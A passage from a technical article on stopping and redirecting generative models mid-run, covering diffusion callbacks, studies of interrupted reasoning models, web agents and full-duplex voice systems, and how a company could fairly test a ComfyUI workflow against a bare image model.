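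| Pause | places where a pause makes sense | a way to wait or to save the state | in ComfyUI, the pause itself |
| Resume | a record of which outputs are still valid | storage for those outputs | a way to return unfinished work |

The same graph can therefore be easy or hard to interrupt, depending on the program that runs it. An ordinary script with no graph could also resume after a stop if it ran the same operations in order and saved each result to disk, but its programmer would have to track which saved results were out of date.

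## Stopping and redirecting a neural model while it runs

A short script can let a user stop a diffusion model between sampling steps, look at the unfinished picture, or change the prompt and continue. This doesn't require a workflow, so the strong form of Chen and colleagues' claim, that neural models are "noninterruptible", is false. Getting a good result afterward is harder than interrupting the model. Models that stop promptly may still fail to apply a correction or continue the original task.

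### Halting a diffusion model

Diffusers, Hugging Face's open-source library, can run an image model with a single command that takes a prompt and a number of steps and returns a picture. The programmer can also supply a callback, a function that the library runs after every sampling step. In an example from Hugging Face's *Pipeline callbacks*, a model is generating a picture of a cat in 50 steps, and the callback stops it when the step counter reaches 10. The counter starts at zero, so 11 steps run. A programmer could instead have the callback check whether the user has pressed a stop button.

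The library can also pass the unfinished latent to the callback. A script could save the latent after every step, along with any earlier predictions the sampling method needs, and resume from it later. A ComfyUI user who stops the beach workflow during sampling loses the latent, so in this respect the script is easier to interrupt than the workflow.

For a preview, the callback can turn each cell of the latent directly into a coloured pixel. The latent of Stable Diffusion XL has four numbers per cell, which the documentation converts to a red value with

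red = 60a − 60b + 25c − 70d + 150.

Green and blue use different weights. Making this preview takes far less computation than running the decoder, so the program can make one after every step. A picture 1,024 pixels wide gives a preview 128 pixels wide, which is large enough to show a horizon in the wrong place.

### Changing the prompt during sampling

A callback can also redirect the remaining steps. An example in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* replaces the encoded prompt partway through and sets the guidance to zero. This is meant to save time, because without guidance the network makes one prediction per step instead of two. If a program turns guidance off after 10 of 25 steps, the network makes 35 predictions instead of 50.

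The same method works for a user who has changed their mind. The program encodes the new prompt, and the next step uses it. How much the picture changes depends on how much noise is left. Partway through sampling, the latent is roughly a mixture

z_t = a_t·z_0 + b_t·ε,

where z_0 is the finished latent, ε is noise, and b_t shrinks as sampling proceeds.

Noise hides small features more than large ones. Suppose the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 1, and the sky is brighter than the sand by 0.2. Comparing two neighbouring cells would not reveal the difference, but averaging over blocks of 32 by 32 cells reduces the noise by a factor of 32, to about 0.03, so the difference becomes clear. A ripple in the sand of the same strength remains hidden because it covers too few cells to average over. The network can therefore determine the large shapes while the latent is still very noisy,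 but has to leave the texture until later.

Later steps start from a latent that already contains those shapes. If the user changes "beach" to "mountain lake" at step 15 of 26, the lake will probably keep the beach's shoreline and horizon. This works because the two scenes are similar, but changing "beach" to "portrait of a cat" at the same point would probably produce an incoherent image or a beach with the texture of fur.

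To change the layout late in the run, the user has to return to a noisier latent. If the program saved the latent after step 5, it can load it and run the remaining 21 steps with the new prompt. That is only five steps fewer than starting again, so redirecting a picture is mostly useful for changing details.

### Halting a token-by-token model

A program can stop a language model after any token, and the text written so far remains readable. A user who stops an essay after the second paragraph can keep those two paragraphs and ask for a different third. A model that generates pictures from tokens can stop in the same way. OpenAI's image service can send partial pictures to a developer's program before the final one is ready.

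A new instruction affects only what comes next, unless the program deletes some of the text and returns to an earlier point.

Stopping is less useful when the model reasons for a long time before it answers, because a user who stops it during the reasoning gets notes but no answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests what happens when someone interrupts. It reports that the open model GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average on a set of programming problems.

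### Interrupting a reasoning model

Wu and colleagues first let a model finish each problem and recorded its reasoning. They then cut the reasoning at a chosen point between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted a message, and let the model continue:

M(q, r_{:X}, i) → (r′, a′).

Here q is the problem, r_{:X} is the reasoning up to point X, and i is the inserted message. The model M produces the rest of its reasoning, r′, and an answer, a′. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 on mathematics and programming problems.

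Some messages forced the model to stop reasoning and answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning the model had already done, with a few exceptions, mostly with Magistral. Computer scientists call this pattern anytime behaviour, and it is what a user would want from a stop button.

Other messages were requests to hurry or corrections to the problem itself. To create the corrections, the team changed a condition in a known problem and later supplied the original condition as an update. In one programming problem, a jury gave each band a score from 0 to y, and the update changed the range to 1 to y. The model could get the right answer only by using the update. To check that the models had not memorised the original answers, the team also gave them the altered problems without updates, and almost none of their answers matched the originals.

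Each kind of message had a typical failure:

| Message | Typical failure | Size of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and answer | "reasoning leakage": the model continues reasoning inside its answer | answers up to ten times as long |
| Hurry up | "panic": the model ends its reasoning almost at once and answers wrongly | accuracy down by up to 30%; over 90% of new errors |
| The problem has changed | "self-doubt": the model questions the update and continues with the old problem | accuracy down by up to 60%; about 80% of errors |

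The shares of errors come from interruptions at the 30% point. The paper attributes over 90% of new errors to panic in one place and up to 80% of the lost performance in another. By either measure, panic is the main problem on hard tasks. On easy tasks, the models hurried without losing much accuracy.

With leakage, the model keeps reasoning in its answer after the program closes the reasoning section at the user's request. In programming tasks, it sometimes reasoned in code comments. The user therefore waits longer than expected after pressing stop, although a program could still cut off the answer after a fixed number of tokens.

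The largest drops, of up to 60%, came when an update arrived late in the reasoning. The team reduced them by adding a short passage after the update, written as if by the model, stating that the user had provided the update and that the reasoning should now take it into account. This removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets, but not on competition mathematics or programming. Different wording worked equally well. At least part of the weakness therefore came from how the program presented the update, which a developer can fix without changing the model.

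Redirecting a model can also take much less computation than restarting it. With the added passage, GPT-OSS solved programming problems with about the same accuracy no matter when the update arrived, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the normal amount. Abandoning a run at the 90% point and starting again would take about 190%.

The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 could use updates, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version did badly with them even on simple arithmetic problems. Training or prompting a model to reason more briefly may not help. When the team used a method that keeps each reasoning step short, the panic rate on competition mathematics rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

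### Interrupting an agent on the web

Redirecting an agent that acts on websites poses an additional difficulty, because the agent may already have acted on the old request. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind* using InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The user interrupts to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. By default, the message arrives once the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took in an uninterrupted run of the initial request.

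In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. An agent that only noted the new starting point reported times for the old route, which was still on the screen. A successful agent changed the "From" field and recalculated the route before answering.

These are the results for added requirements, worked out from the number of tasks in each category:

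| Model | Completed with the update, per cent | Completed without receiving it, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 12 |
| Qwen3 | 27 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 | 8 |

The models used the new information. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the update, and Opus took about one action fewer on average than without an update. Only one to five tasks per model went from success to failure when the update arrived.

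The table does not show how much the interruption hurt performance, because the agents in the last column never learned about the added requirement and were bound to fail most tasks. A fairer comparison would give an agent the complete request at the start. If Opus then completed 57% of the tasks, the interruption would have done almost no harm, but if it completed 80%, the interruption would have done a lot.

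The tests with several interruptions have the same limitation. Opus completed 5% of the tasks when it received no updates and 42% when it received three, but each update contained information that the task required. DeepSeek's slight decline between the second and third updates, which Zou and colleagues describe as instructive, amounts to one task out of 165.

All six models are about a year old or older, as are the main models in the ICML study. Newer models would probably do better, but there appear to be no published results for them on either benchmark.

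### Speech models that listen while they speak

People often interrupt one another in conversation, so developers of voice systems have worked on handling interruptions more than most developers have. The older design is a chained pipeline, also called a cascade. A speech recogniser turns the user's voice into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. A separate detector decides when the user has started or finished speaking. This is a small explicit workflow, and a developer can adjust or replace each stage.

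The alternative is a full-duplex model, a single neural network that takes in sound while it produces speech. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, describe how to make one from an ordinary speech model that waits for its turn. Both kinds generate their output in units:

p(Y | X) = ∏ p(Y_i | X_i, H_i).

X_i is the latest sound from the user, H_i is the conversation so far, and Y_i is what the model produces next. X_i is everything the user says in one turn in a turn-based model, but can be as little as 80 milliseconds of sound in the full-duplex version. The full-duplex version checks for new input about 12 times a second, and an interruption is part of the next input.

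The model also has to learn what to do with that input. The team joined ordinary conversations into long recordings in which half of the user's new turns interrupted the model. Shortly after the user's voice began, they put a special token in the training data that meant the model should stop talking. Because this token was rare, mistakes on it counted 20 times as much as mistakes on ordinary words.

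Chang and colleagues compared the result with other full-duplex models on Full-Duplex-Bench:

| Model | Interruptions handled, per cent | Delay, seconds | User's pauses respected, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 80 ms units | 99.5 | 0.40 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 1,040 ms units | 99.5 | 1.30 | 61.6 |
| PersonaPlex | 95.0 | 0.29 | 31.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 98.5 | 0.35 | 69.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 94.5 | 1.89 | 91.2 |
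| Moshi | 89.5 | 1.23 | 0.0 |

Users can interrupt these models, usually in about a second or less. The last column shows how often the models start talking when the user pauses, a common side effect. With the shortest units, Qwen3-Omni-D2 did this during nearly four in five pauses. Longer units made it do this less often but react more slowly.

The conversion also made the model less capable. The original Qwen3-Omni scored 86.8 on the VoiceBench tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and the full-duplex version with 80-millisecond units scored 70.1. The lower score was still the best among the full-duplex models the team tested.

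A model that stops quickly when interrupted may still fail to respond to what the user said. The model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) stopped and answered sooner than Moshi and Freeze-Omni, but responded to fewer interruptions. However, one model in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) stopped the fastest in its comparison, after 0.74 seconds, and also had the highest or joint-highest score for responding, at 0.72.

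### Single speech models compared with pipelines

OpenAI argues in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that a single model handles interruptions better because it avoids the delays and "brittle handoffs" between separate stages. Chen and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. OpenAI's main evidence is that GPT‑Live‑1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than OpenAI's own GPT-Realtime-2.1, a comparison that does not include a chained pipeline.

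*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-Live with pipelines built with two open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit. In 15 calls, each system negotiated the price of a truck journey with a simulated haulier, whose lines came from recordings. The haulier sometimes interrupted with a question and sometimes only said something like "uh-huh", in which case the agent should have kept talking. The team also checked moments when nobody spoke over the agent.

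| Result | Pipecat pipeline | LiveKit pipeline | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for a real interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Median time to stop | 344 ms | 878 ms | 1,242 ms |
| Stopped for "uh-huh" | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped when nobody had spoken | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| Continued its sentence after stopping for "uh-huh" | 5 of 26 | 5 of 21 | 10 of 19 |

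All three systems nearly always stopped for a real interruption. Pipecat was the fastest, but it ran on the same computer as the test program, while the other two sent sound over the internet. GPT-Live's times are also hard to interpret because it often paused on its own, so some of its stops were probably coincidences. The times measure what a caller would experience and do not establish that a pipeline is inherently faster.

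The systems differed more in what they did next. Pipecat treated "uh-huh" as an answer to its offer in 10 of 26 cases, and GPT-Live did so in 1 of 19. An "ok" spoken over the agent led it to register a deal in 3 of the 15 Pipecat calls, 2 of the 15 LiveKit calls, and none of the GPT-Live calls. The counts are small, and the team did not test them statistically.

In one Pipecat call, the agent had only begun to make an offer when the haulier said "ok". But the conversation log contained the agent's whole message, including a closing question about whether they had a deal, so the language model treated the "ok" as the answer to a question the haulier had never heard. A developer could correct this by logging only the words the agent had spoken.

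GPT-Live, a single model, handled a casual "ok" better than the pipelines, which ran with their default settings. A developer could make the pipelines less sensitive, for example by requiring a minimum number of words before the agent stops. GPT-Live has no such options and its internal stages are hidden, so developers have fewer ways to fix bad behaviour.

Better turn detection can make a pipeline very competitive. A chained system with the detector from *HiThink Turn* (2026) had the highest overall interaction score in that paper's comparison on Full-Duplex-Bench. Letting the detector act as soon as the user's intention was clear, instead of waiting for the complete sentence, raised its success rate on interruptions from 89% to 98% and cut its average decision time from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds.

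The two designs can also work together. *RelayS2S* (Mai, 2026) used a fast full-duplex model to begin each reply and a slower pipeline with a stronger language model to finish it. The fast model kept listening for interruptions. On real conversations, the combination cut the average delay before the reply by 479 milliseconds and kept 99% of the pipeline's text quality.

### Remembering the task after an interruption

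Stopping on time helps little if the model then gives the wrong answer. In *EchoChain*, Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) interrupted four commercial voice models with new information and checked whether the rest of the reply took it into account. In one conversation, the user mentioned avoiding caffeine, and the assistant acknowledged this but then recommended a caffeinated drink. In others, the model stopped following an earlier instruction or answered the interruption but not the original request.

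In a test of 200 interrupted conversations, Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5%, GPT-realtime 45.0%, Amazon Nova Sonic 2 26.5%, and Gemini Live 2.5 16.5%. A reply had to meet every requirement to pass. The test was deliberately hard, because human reviewers considered a conversation for inclusion only after an automatic check had found a failure in it, so these models would do better in ordinary use.

For 48 of the conversations, Modi and colleagues also gave the models the same information after a complete reply instead of during it, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks. Failures across the four models fell from 92 to 55, a drop of 40%. Interruption therefore seems to have caused many of the errors, though the true effect may be smaller. If the team chose conversations partly because a model had failed when interrupted, some of those failures would have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

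Single models did better than a pipeline in a related test. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people who changed their minds mid-request, such as asking for a flight to New York and then switching to Boston. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of these tasks and the chained pipeline 18%. The percentages fit 10 and 3 successes out of 17, so the samples were small. The pipeline was also the slowest system overall, taking an average of 10.1 seconds to deliver the requested information, compared with 4.3 to 8.4 seconds for the others. It used GPT-4o, and a newer language model might have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

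Speech models have continued to improve. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* reports that a model from Thinking Machines scored 77.8 for interaction quality on FD-bench V1.5, an earlier version of the benchmark, compared with 46.8 for GPT-realtime-2.0 on its lowest reasoning setting. The Thinking Machines model took 0.40 seconds to respond after the user's turn, and GPT-realtime-2.0 took 1.18 seconds. FD-bench V1.5 measures how a model reacts to overlapping speech, so a high score does not necessarily mean the model would do well on *EchoChain*.

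### Video that responds to new prompts

Some video models also accept new instructions during generation. They produce a few frames at a time, each group based on the previous ones, and the program can change the prompt between groups. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene that users can move around in, and they can type a request to change the weather or add a character while the scene is running.

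Video generated in sequence is easier to redirect than a single picture because the later frames have not yet been generated. If a user watching a beach asks for a storm, the model can bring in clouds over the next few seconds while keeping the shoreline in place. It cannot change the frames the user has already seen. Those frames also influence the new ones, so a sudden change of scene may be harder than a gradual one. If a model instead generates every frame of a clip together, a new prompt halfway through sampling affects the whole clip, with the same limits on layout as in a picture.

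### Architecture and access

Whether a user can interrupt a model also depends on who runs it. Wu and colleagues could not properly test closed models because the companies' APIs did not let anyone stop the reasoning and insert an update. They tried an approximation with GPT-5.4-Mini but did not consider it a faithful substitute.

Yet OpenAI had already given ChatGPT users a similar control. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button that lets users add information while the model is working on a long query, without restarting it. *ChatGPT now lets users add context to live queries without restarting* (Fla, 2025) dates the feature to November 2025. It covered GPT-5 Pro and deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT searches for sources and writes a report. So the obstacle for researchers was the developer interface rather than the neural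 network.

Users who press the button have no direct way to tell how OpenAI applies the update. The company could insert it into the model's reasoning, wait for a break between searches, or restart part of the work. OpenAI does not seem to have published how often the final answer reflects the new information.

Showing results earlier can also make a slow model easier to interrupt. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a feature introduced in October lets GPT-6 begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools. Users can then step in sooner if they see the answer going in the wrong direction.

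Someone who runs an open model such as Stable Diffusion XL or Qwen3 on their own computer can stop it after any step or token, save its state and change its instructions, without waiting for a company to add these features. A ComfyUI user who calls a closed model through a partner node has a visible workflow but can interrupt the model only in the ways its provider allows.

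## Testing the claim on a pipeline of one's own

Published scores come from other people's requests, models and settings, so they can't show which design suits a particular user. Suppose a travel company makes beach pictures for brochures and wants to know whether its designers should send changes straight to an image-editing model or use a ComfyUI workflow that contains the same model. It can find out by testing both on its own requests.

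### Collecting the requests

The company should start with changes that its designers and clients have really asked for, taken from old emails and comments on drafts. It can sort them into four kinds:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting | The nebula should be fainter |
| Step | The shoreline should follow this sketch |
| Part of a result | The coat should be red |
| Change of mind during a run | The sky should be stormy instead |

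Each request should describe the result rather than the operation. A request such as "Lower the nebula strength to 0.3" favours the workflow because the bare model has no such setting. Some of the requests in Chen and colleagues' 120-task study had this fault.

Real requests also differ from those in benchmarks. For *REALEDIT* (2025), Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected requests from two Reddit forums where people ask for help with photographs. People most often asked to remove something or enhance the picture. Older test sets contained many more requests to add objects, which photographers seldom need because what they wanted is usually already in the frame. EdiVal-Bench has no enhancement category.

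The mix of requests can determine which system performs better. In *EditAgent* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues asked five professional retouchers to mark the usable results in 600 sets of edits. Some edits came from a general editing model and others from specialised methods, such as object removal and brightness adjustment. Only the general model produced usable results in 73.8% of the style and effects sets, while only the specialised methods did in 72.5% of the enhancement sets. The company should therefore include each kind of request about as often as its clients make it, and report the results for each kind separately.

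### Using the same model on both sides

Both arms of the test (the bare model and the workflow) need the same image model at the same version, resolution and number of sampling steps. Resolution alone can matter more than the workflow. EditAgent is a program that splits a request into steps, tries several methods for each, and has a vision-language model choose the best result. These are the overall EdiVal-Bench scores after three edits with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511:

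| Resolution | Bare model | Inside EditAgent |
|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels | 47.6 | 55.5 |
| 1,024 pixels | 59.8 | 62.6 |

Doubling the resolution raised the bare model's score by 12 points, while adding the workflow raised it by 8 points at the lower resolution and 3 at the higher one.

Much of the gain from EditAgent also came from its extra tools. At 512 pixels, planning the steps, checking them and retrying with the same editor raised the score only from 47.6 to 49.4. Specialised methods added 2.9 points, and better ways of comparing the results added another 3.1. The first gain, of 1.8 points, is the better estimate of what explicit steps contribute. The company may still prefer the full system, but only part of its improvement comes from those steps.

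A workflow also often uses more computation. EditAgent took 6.3 hours of processor time on a benchmark that the bare FLUX.2-klein-9B finished in 0.5 hours. In a third arm, the bare model can make several pictures and a program can choose one, to check whether extra attempts explain the workflow's success. Xu and colleagues included this control in their study of 600 sets. The chosen edit was usable in 45.2% of sets when all the candidates came from the general model, and in 68.2% when specialised methods were available, even though the general-model group had more candidates.

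If people operate the systems, the bare model also needs a good interface. Croisdale and colleagues used the same image generator for their canvas and their chat window, and improved the chat window so that people could generate many images at once, edit earlier messages and redo any result.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Edit success | share of requests carried out, according to raters who don't know which system made the picture |
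| Unintended change | difference from the source picture outside the target area |
| Time to an accepted result | minutes from reading the request to accepting a picture |
| Compute | processor time or money, including rejected attempts |
| Stop delay | seconds from pressing stop until the computation ends |
| Work kept | share of the finished work that the next run does not repeat |
| Success after a redirect | share of runs that meet the final request within a set limit |

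For a remote model, the stop delay has to come from the provider's records or the bill.

**Unintended change.** Comparing the whole picture with the original penalises the requested change as much as accidental damage, as *Agent Banana* (2026) points out. *MIRAGE* (2026) measures only the area outside all the target masks. Someone should draw these masks before either system runs, and they should cover any shadow or reflection that ought to change. *Agent Banana* instead finds the background automatically by selecting pixels that changed little. That saves work but could exclude a large accidental change from the measurement.

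Even with a good mask, pixel measures can exaggerate the damage. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin, 2026) tests a method that briefly removes the source picture from the model's input during sampling. On FLUX.2-klein-9B, SSIM, a measure of similarity in local structure, fell from 0.939 to 0.899 outside the mask. The rating from GPT-4.1, which scored only unrequested changes, fell from 8.70 to 8.54 out of 10, a difference that was not statistically significant. SSIM drops sharply when a picture shifts by a few pixels, even though a viewer may not notice the shift. The team considers the GPT-4.1 score closer to what people see, but did not test either measure against human judgements. The company could use both measures and have a person look at the pictures where the results conflict.

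The judge, human or automatic, needs narrow instructions. *GEditBench v2* (2026) instructs its judge to identify the area the edit targets, ignore it, and decide which of two results better preserved the rest. The scoring guide for *MTEdit*, by Chen and colleagues, forbids rewarding general image quality or success at the edit itself. A picture scores 10 only if it has no visible unintended changes, and 6 if such changes are noticeable but the main scene is still recognisable.

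**Work kept.** If an uninterrupted run takes T seconds, the user stops it after s seconds, and finishing it later takes another r seconds, then

work kept = (T − r) / s.

With the illustrative timings for the beach workflow and the checkpoint already loaded, T is 9.2 seconds and sampling step 20 ends at 6.8 seconds. If stopped there, the original workflow needs another 8.4 seconds to finish, so it keeps 12% of the work done before the stop. Splitting the sampler in half raises this to 69%. A script that runs the bare model and saves its full state after every step keeps essentially 100%.

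**Success after a redirect.** Zou and colleagues counted how many interrupted runs succeeded within k further actions:

SR(k) = (number of runs with τ ≤ k) / N,

where τ is the number of actions a run needs after the change and N is the total number of runs. For images, k can be a number of seconds. The company should also give each system the final request from the start, to see how much harm the late change did. Counting actions alone can hide a cost. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received an added requirement midway, it took almost the same number of actions on average as without the update, but wrote about 1,700 more tokens per task.

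### People and set-up time

The test should use the designers who will do the work, because skill affects the result. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared laypeople with professional artists on an image generator and found that the artists had an advantage. ComfyUI experts could make a workflow look easy even if the company's designers would struggle with it.

Each designer can use both systems on different requests of similar difficulty, with half starting on each system. This keeps differences in skill between groups from affecting the comparison, but practice with one system may help with the other. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) avoids this practice effect by giving each person only one system, which requires more people. Either way, designers need time to learn an unfamiliar tool. Eleven of the 16 students in the study by Croisdale and colleagues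 said their understanding of the canvas changed during the session.

*Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on four studies by the same team to recommend a practice task that resembles the real ones, followed by free exploration. It also recommends recording every prompt, output, delay and failure, because low usability ratings can result from a slow or unreliable model as well as from a poor interface. In one of the studies, participants could retry a failed generation up to three times before skipping the task. Waiting time needs its own column in the log because it can exceed working time, as it did for one participant in *Brief2Design* (2026).

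The comparison should include the time spent building the workflow. In *TaskArtisan* (2026), people who analysed data with reusable components took longer to set up their analysis than people using chat, but finished repeated steps faster. They averaged 25.3 minutes overall, compared with 21.9 for chat, and the difference was not significant. Whether a workflow saves time overall depends on how often someone reuses it. Chen and colleagues' experts took 773 seconds to build one that merges two images. If it saved 30 seconds per edit, it would take 26 edits to make up that time. The automatic method took 80 seconds, which would take three edits to make up.

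The company could also test repairs by adapting the study design in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026). Participants see a workflow, its intended behaviour and the result of a run. They have eight minutes to decide whether the workflow is faulty, find the region and node responsible, and answer questions about the repair. They can inspect the graph but not edit it, so the company would need to add a stage in which designers fix the fault and run the workflow again.

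### A worked comparison

Suppose the company tries 20 edits with three seeds in each arm, making 60 pictures per arm. The workflow succeeds 48 times (80%) and the bare model 39 times (65%), a difference of 15 percentage points. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 60 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 60) = 0.080.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from roughly −1 to 31 points. The workflow could be much better or very slightly worse, so the test is inconclusive.

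The runs are not independent, though. If a model can't remove a reflection with one seed, it will probably fail with the other two, so three seeds provide less evidence than three different edits, and ignoring this tends to make the interval too narrow. Both arms also attempted the same 20 edits, and a hard edit tends to lower both scores. Ignoring this pairing tends to make the interval too wide.

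Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to deal with both problems. For each edit, the company averages the results over the seeds and subtracts one arm's average from the other's:

d = (workflow successes − bare-model successes) / 3.

The standard error is then the standard deviation of the 20 values of d, divided by √20. The totals of 48 and 39 are compatible with very different answers:

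| Results across the 20 edits | Standard deviation of d | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow has one extra success on 9 edits; 11 ties | 0.17 | 7 to 23 |
| Workflow is ahead on 9 edits by one to three successes and behind on 3; 8 ties | 0.43 | −5 to 35 |
| Workflow wins with all three seeds on 5 edits and loses with all three on 2; 13 ties | 0.59 | −12 to 42 |

These intervals use a multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96 because 20 edits give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. In the first case, the workflow is clearly better on edits like these. In the other two, the company still doesn't know whether the workflow is better, and it could not use the totals to tell the cases apart.

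Miller also gives a formula for the number of distinct edits, n, that a paired test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, it is

n = 7.85 × [ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K] / δ².

Here ω² is how much the true difference varies from edit to edit, σ_A² and σ_B² are how much each arm's results vary between seeds on the same edit, and K is the number of seeds. For the middle row of the table, one set of values that fits is ω² = 0.103 and σ_A² + σ_B² = 0.233. To detect a difference of 15 points, the company would then need:

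| Seeds per edit | Distinct edits | Pictures per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 118 |
| 3 | 64 | 192 |
| 10 | 45 | 450 |

The test would need at least 36 edits, however many seeds it used. If edit requests are easy to find, running 118 edits with one seed each takes the fewest pictures. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take nine times as many edits for the same number of seeds, which is nearly 570 edits with three seeds each.

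The *EditAgent* study was large enough to detect a difference. In 296 of its 600 sets, exactly one of the two chosen edits was usable, and in 217 of those sets it came from the group with specialised methods. The difference was 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 28.

The company should choose its main measure before starting. Testing seven measures on four kinds of request would mean 28 comparisons, and at the 5% level about one would look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, corrects for this across every comparison.

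### How such tests go wrong

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The authors picked the examples | nearly every example works, or the requests match a tool's own sample collection | have someone else draw requests at random before either system runs |
| The baseline is outdated | the workflow contains newer models than the system it beats | rerun the comparison with current versions |
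| Result quality stands in for editability | raters see only finished pictures, with no source image or count of attempts | score edit success and unintended change separately |
| Automatic scores are unreliable | an unedited copy scores well, or the ranking changes with a different judge | check the scores against people for each kind of edit |

The third problem is easy to miss because studies of creative tools often measure quality or the user's experience, and neither shows whether an edit changed the rest of the picture. In *Beyond Productivity*, Cox (2025) reviewed 173 evaluations and found that 90% measured the user's experience and 54% measured the quality of what people made.

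A few simple checks can expose a bad score. One is to score the original picture as if it were the edited one. When Sushko and colleagues did this, the untouched picture got the best result on four of five standard measures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two other checks that would work here. The first compares two sets of results from the same system, which should show no real difference. The second introduces a known change, such as a bird pasted into the sky, which should change the score.

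The checks need to cover each kind of edit, because a judge's accuracy can vary between them. Xu and colleagues measured how often a vision-language model chose a result that retouchers had marked as usable. Showing it all the candidates together, instead of one at a time, raised its overall accuracy from 71.6% to 73.6% but lowered its accuracy on enhancement edits from 65.0% to 36.8%. Adding close-ups and measurements of colour and geometry raised its accuracy on enhancement edits to 80.3%.

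A workflow also has an unfair advantage if the same model chooses its results and scores the test. EditAgent used one model for both on two benchmarks, so the team repeated the scoring with another. The company could also repeat its scoring with a different model, or have its designers score a random sample without knowing which system made each picture.
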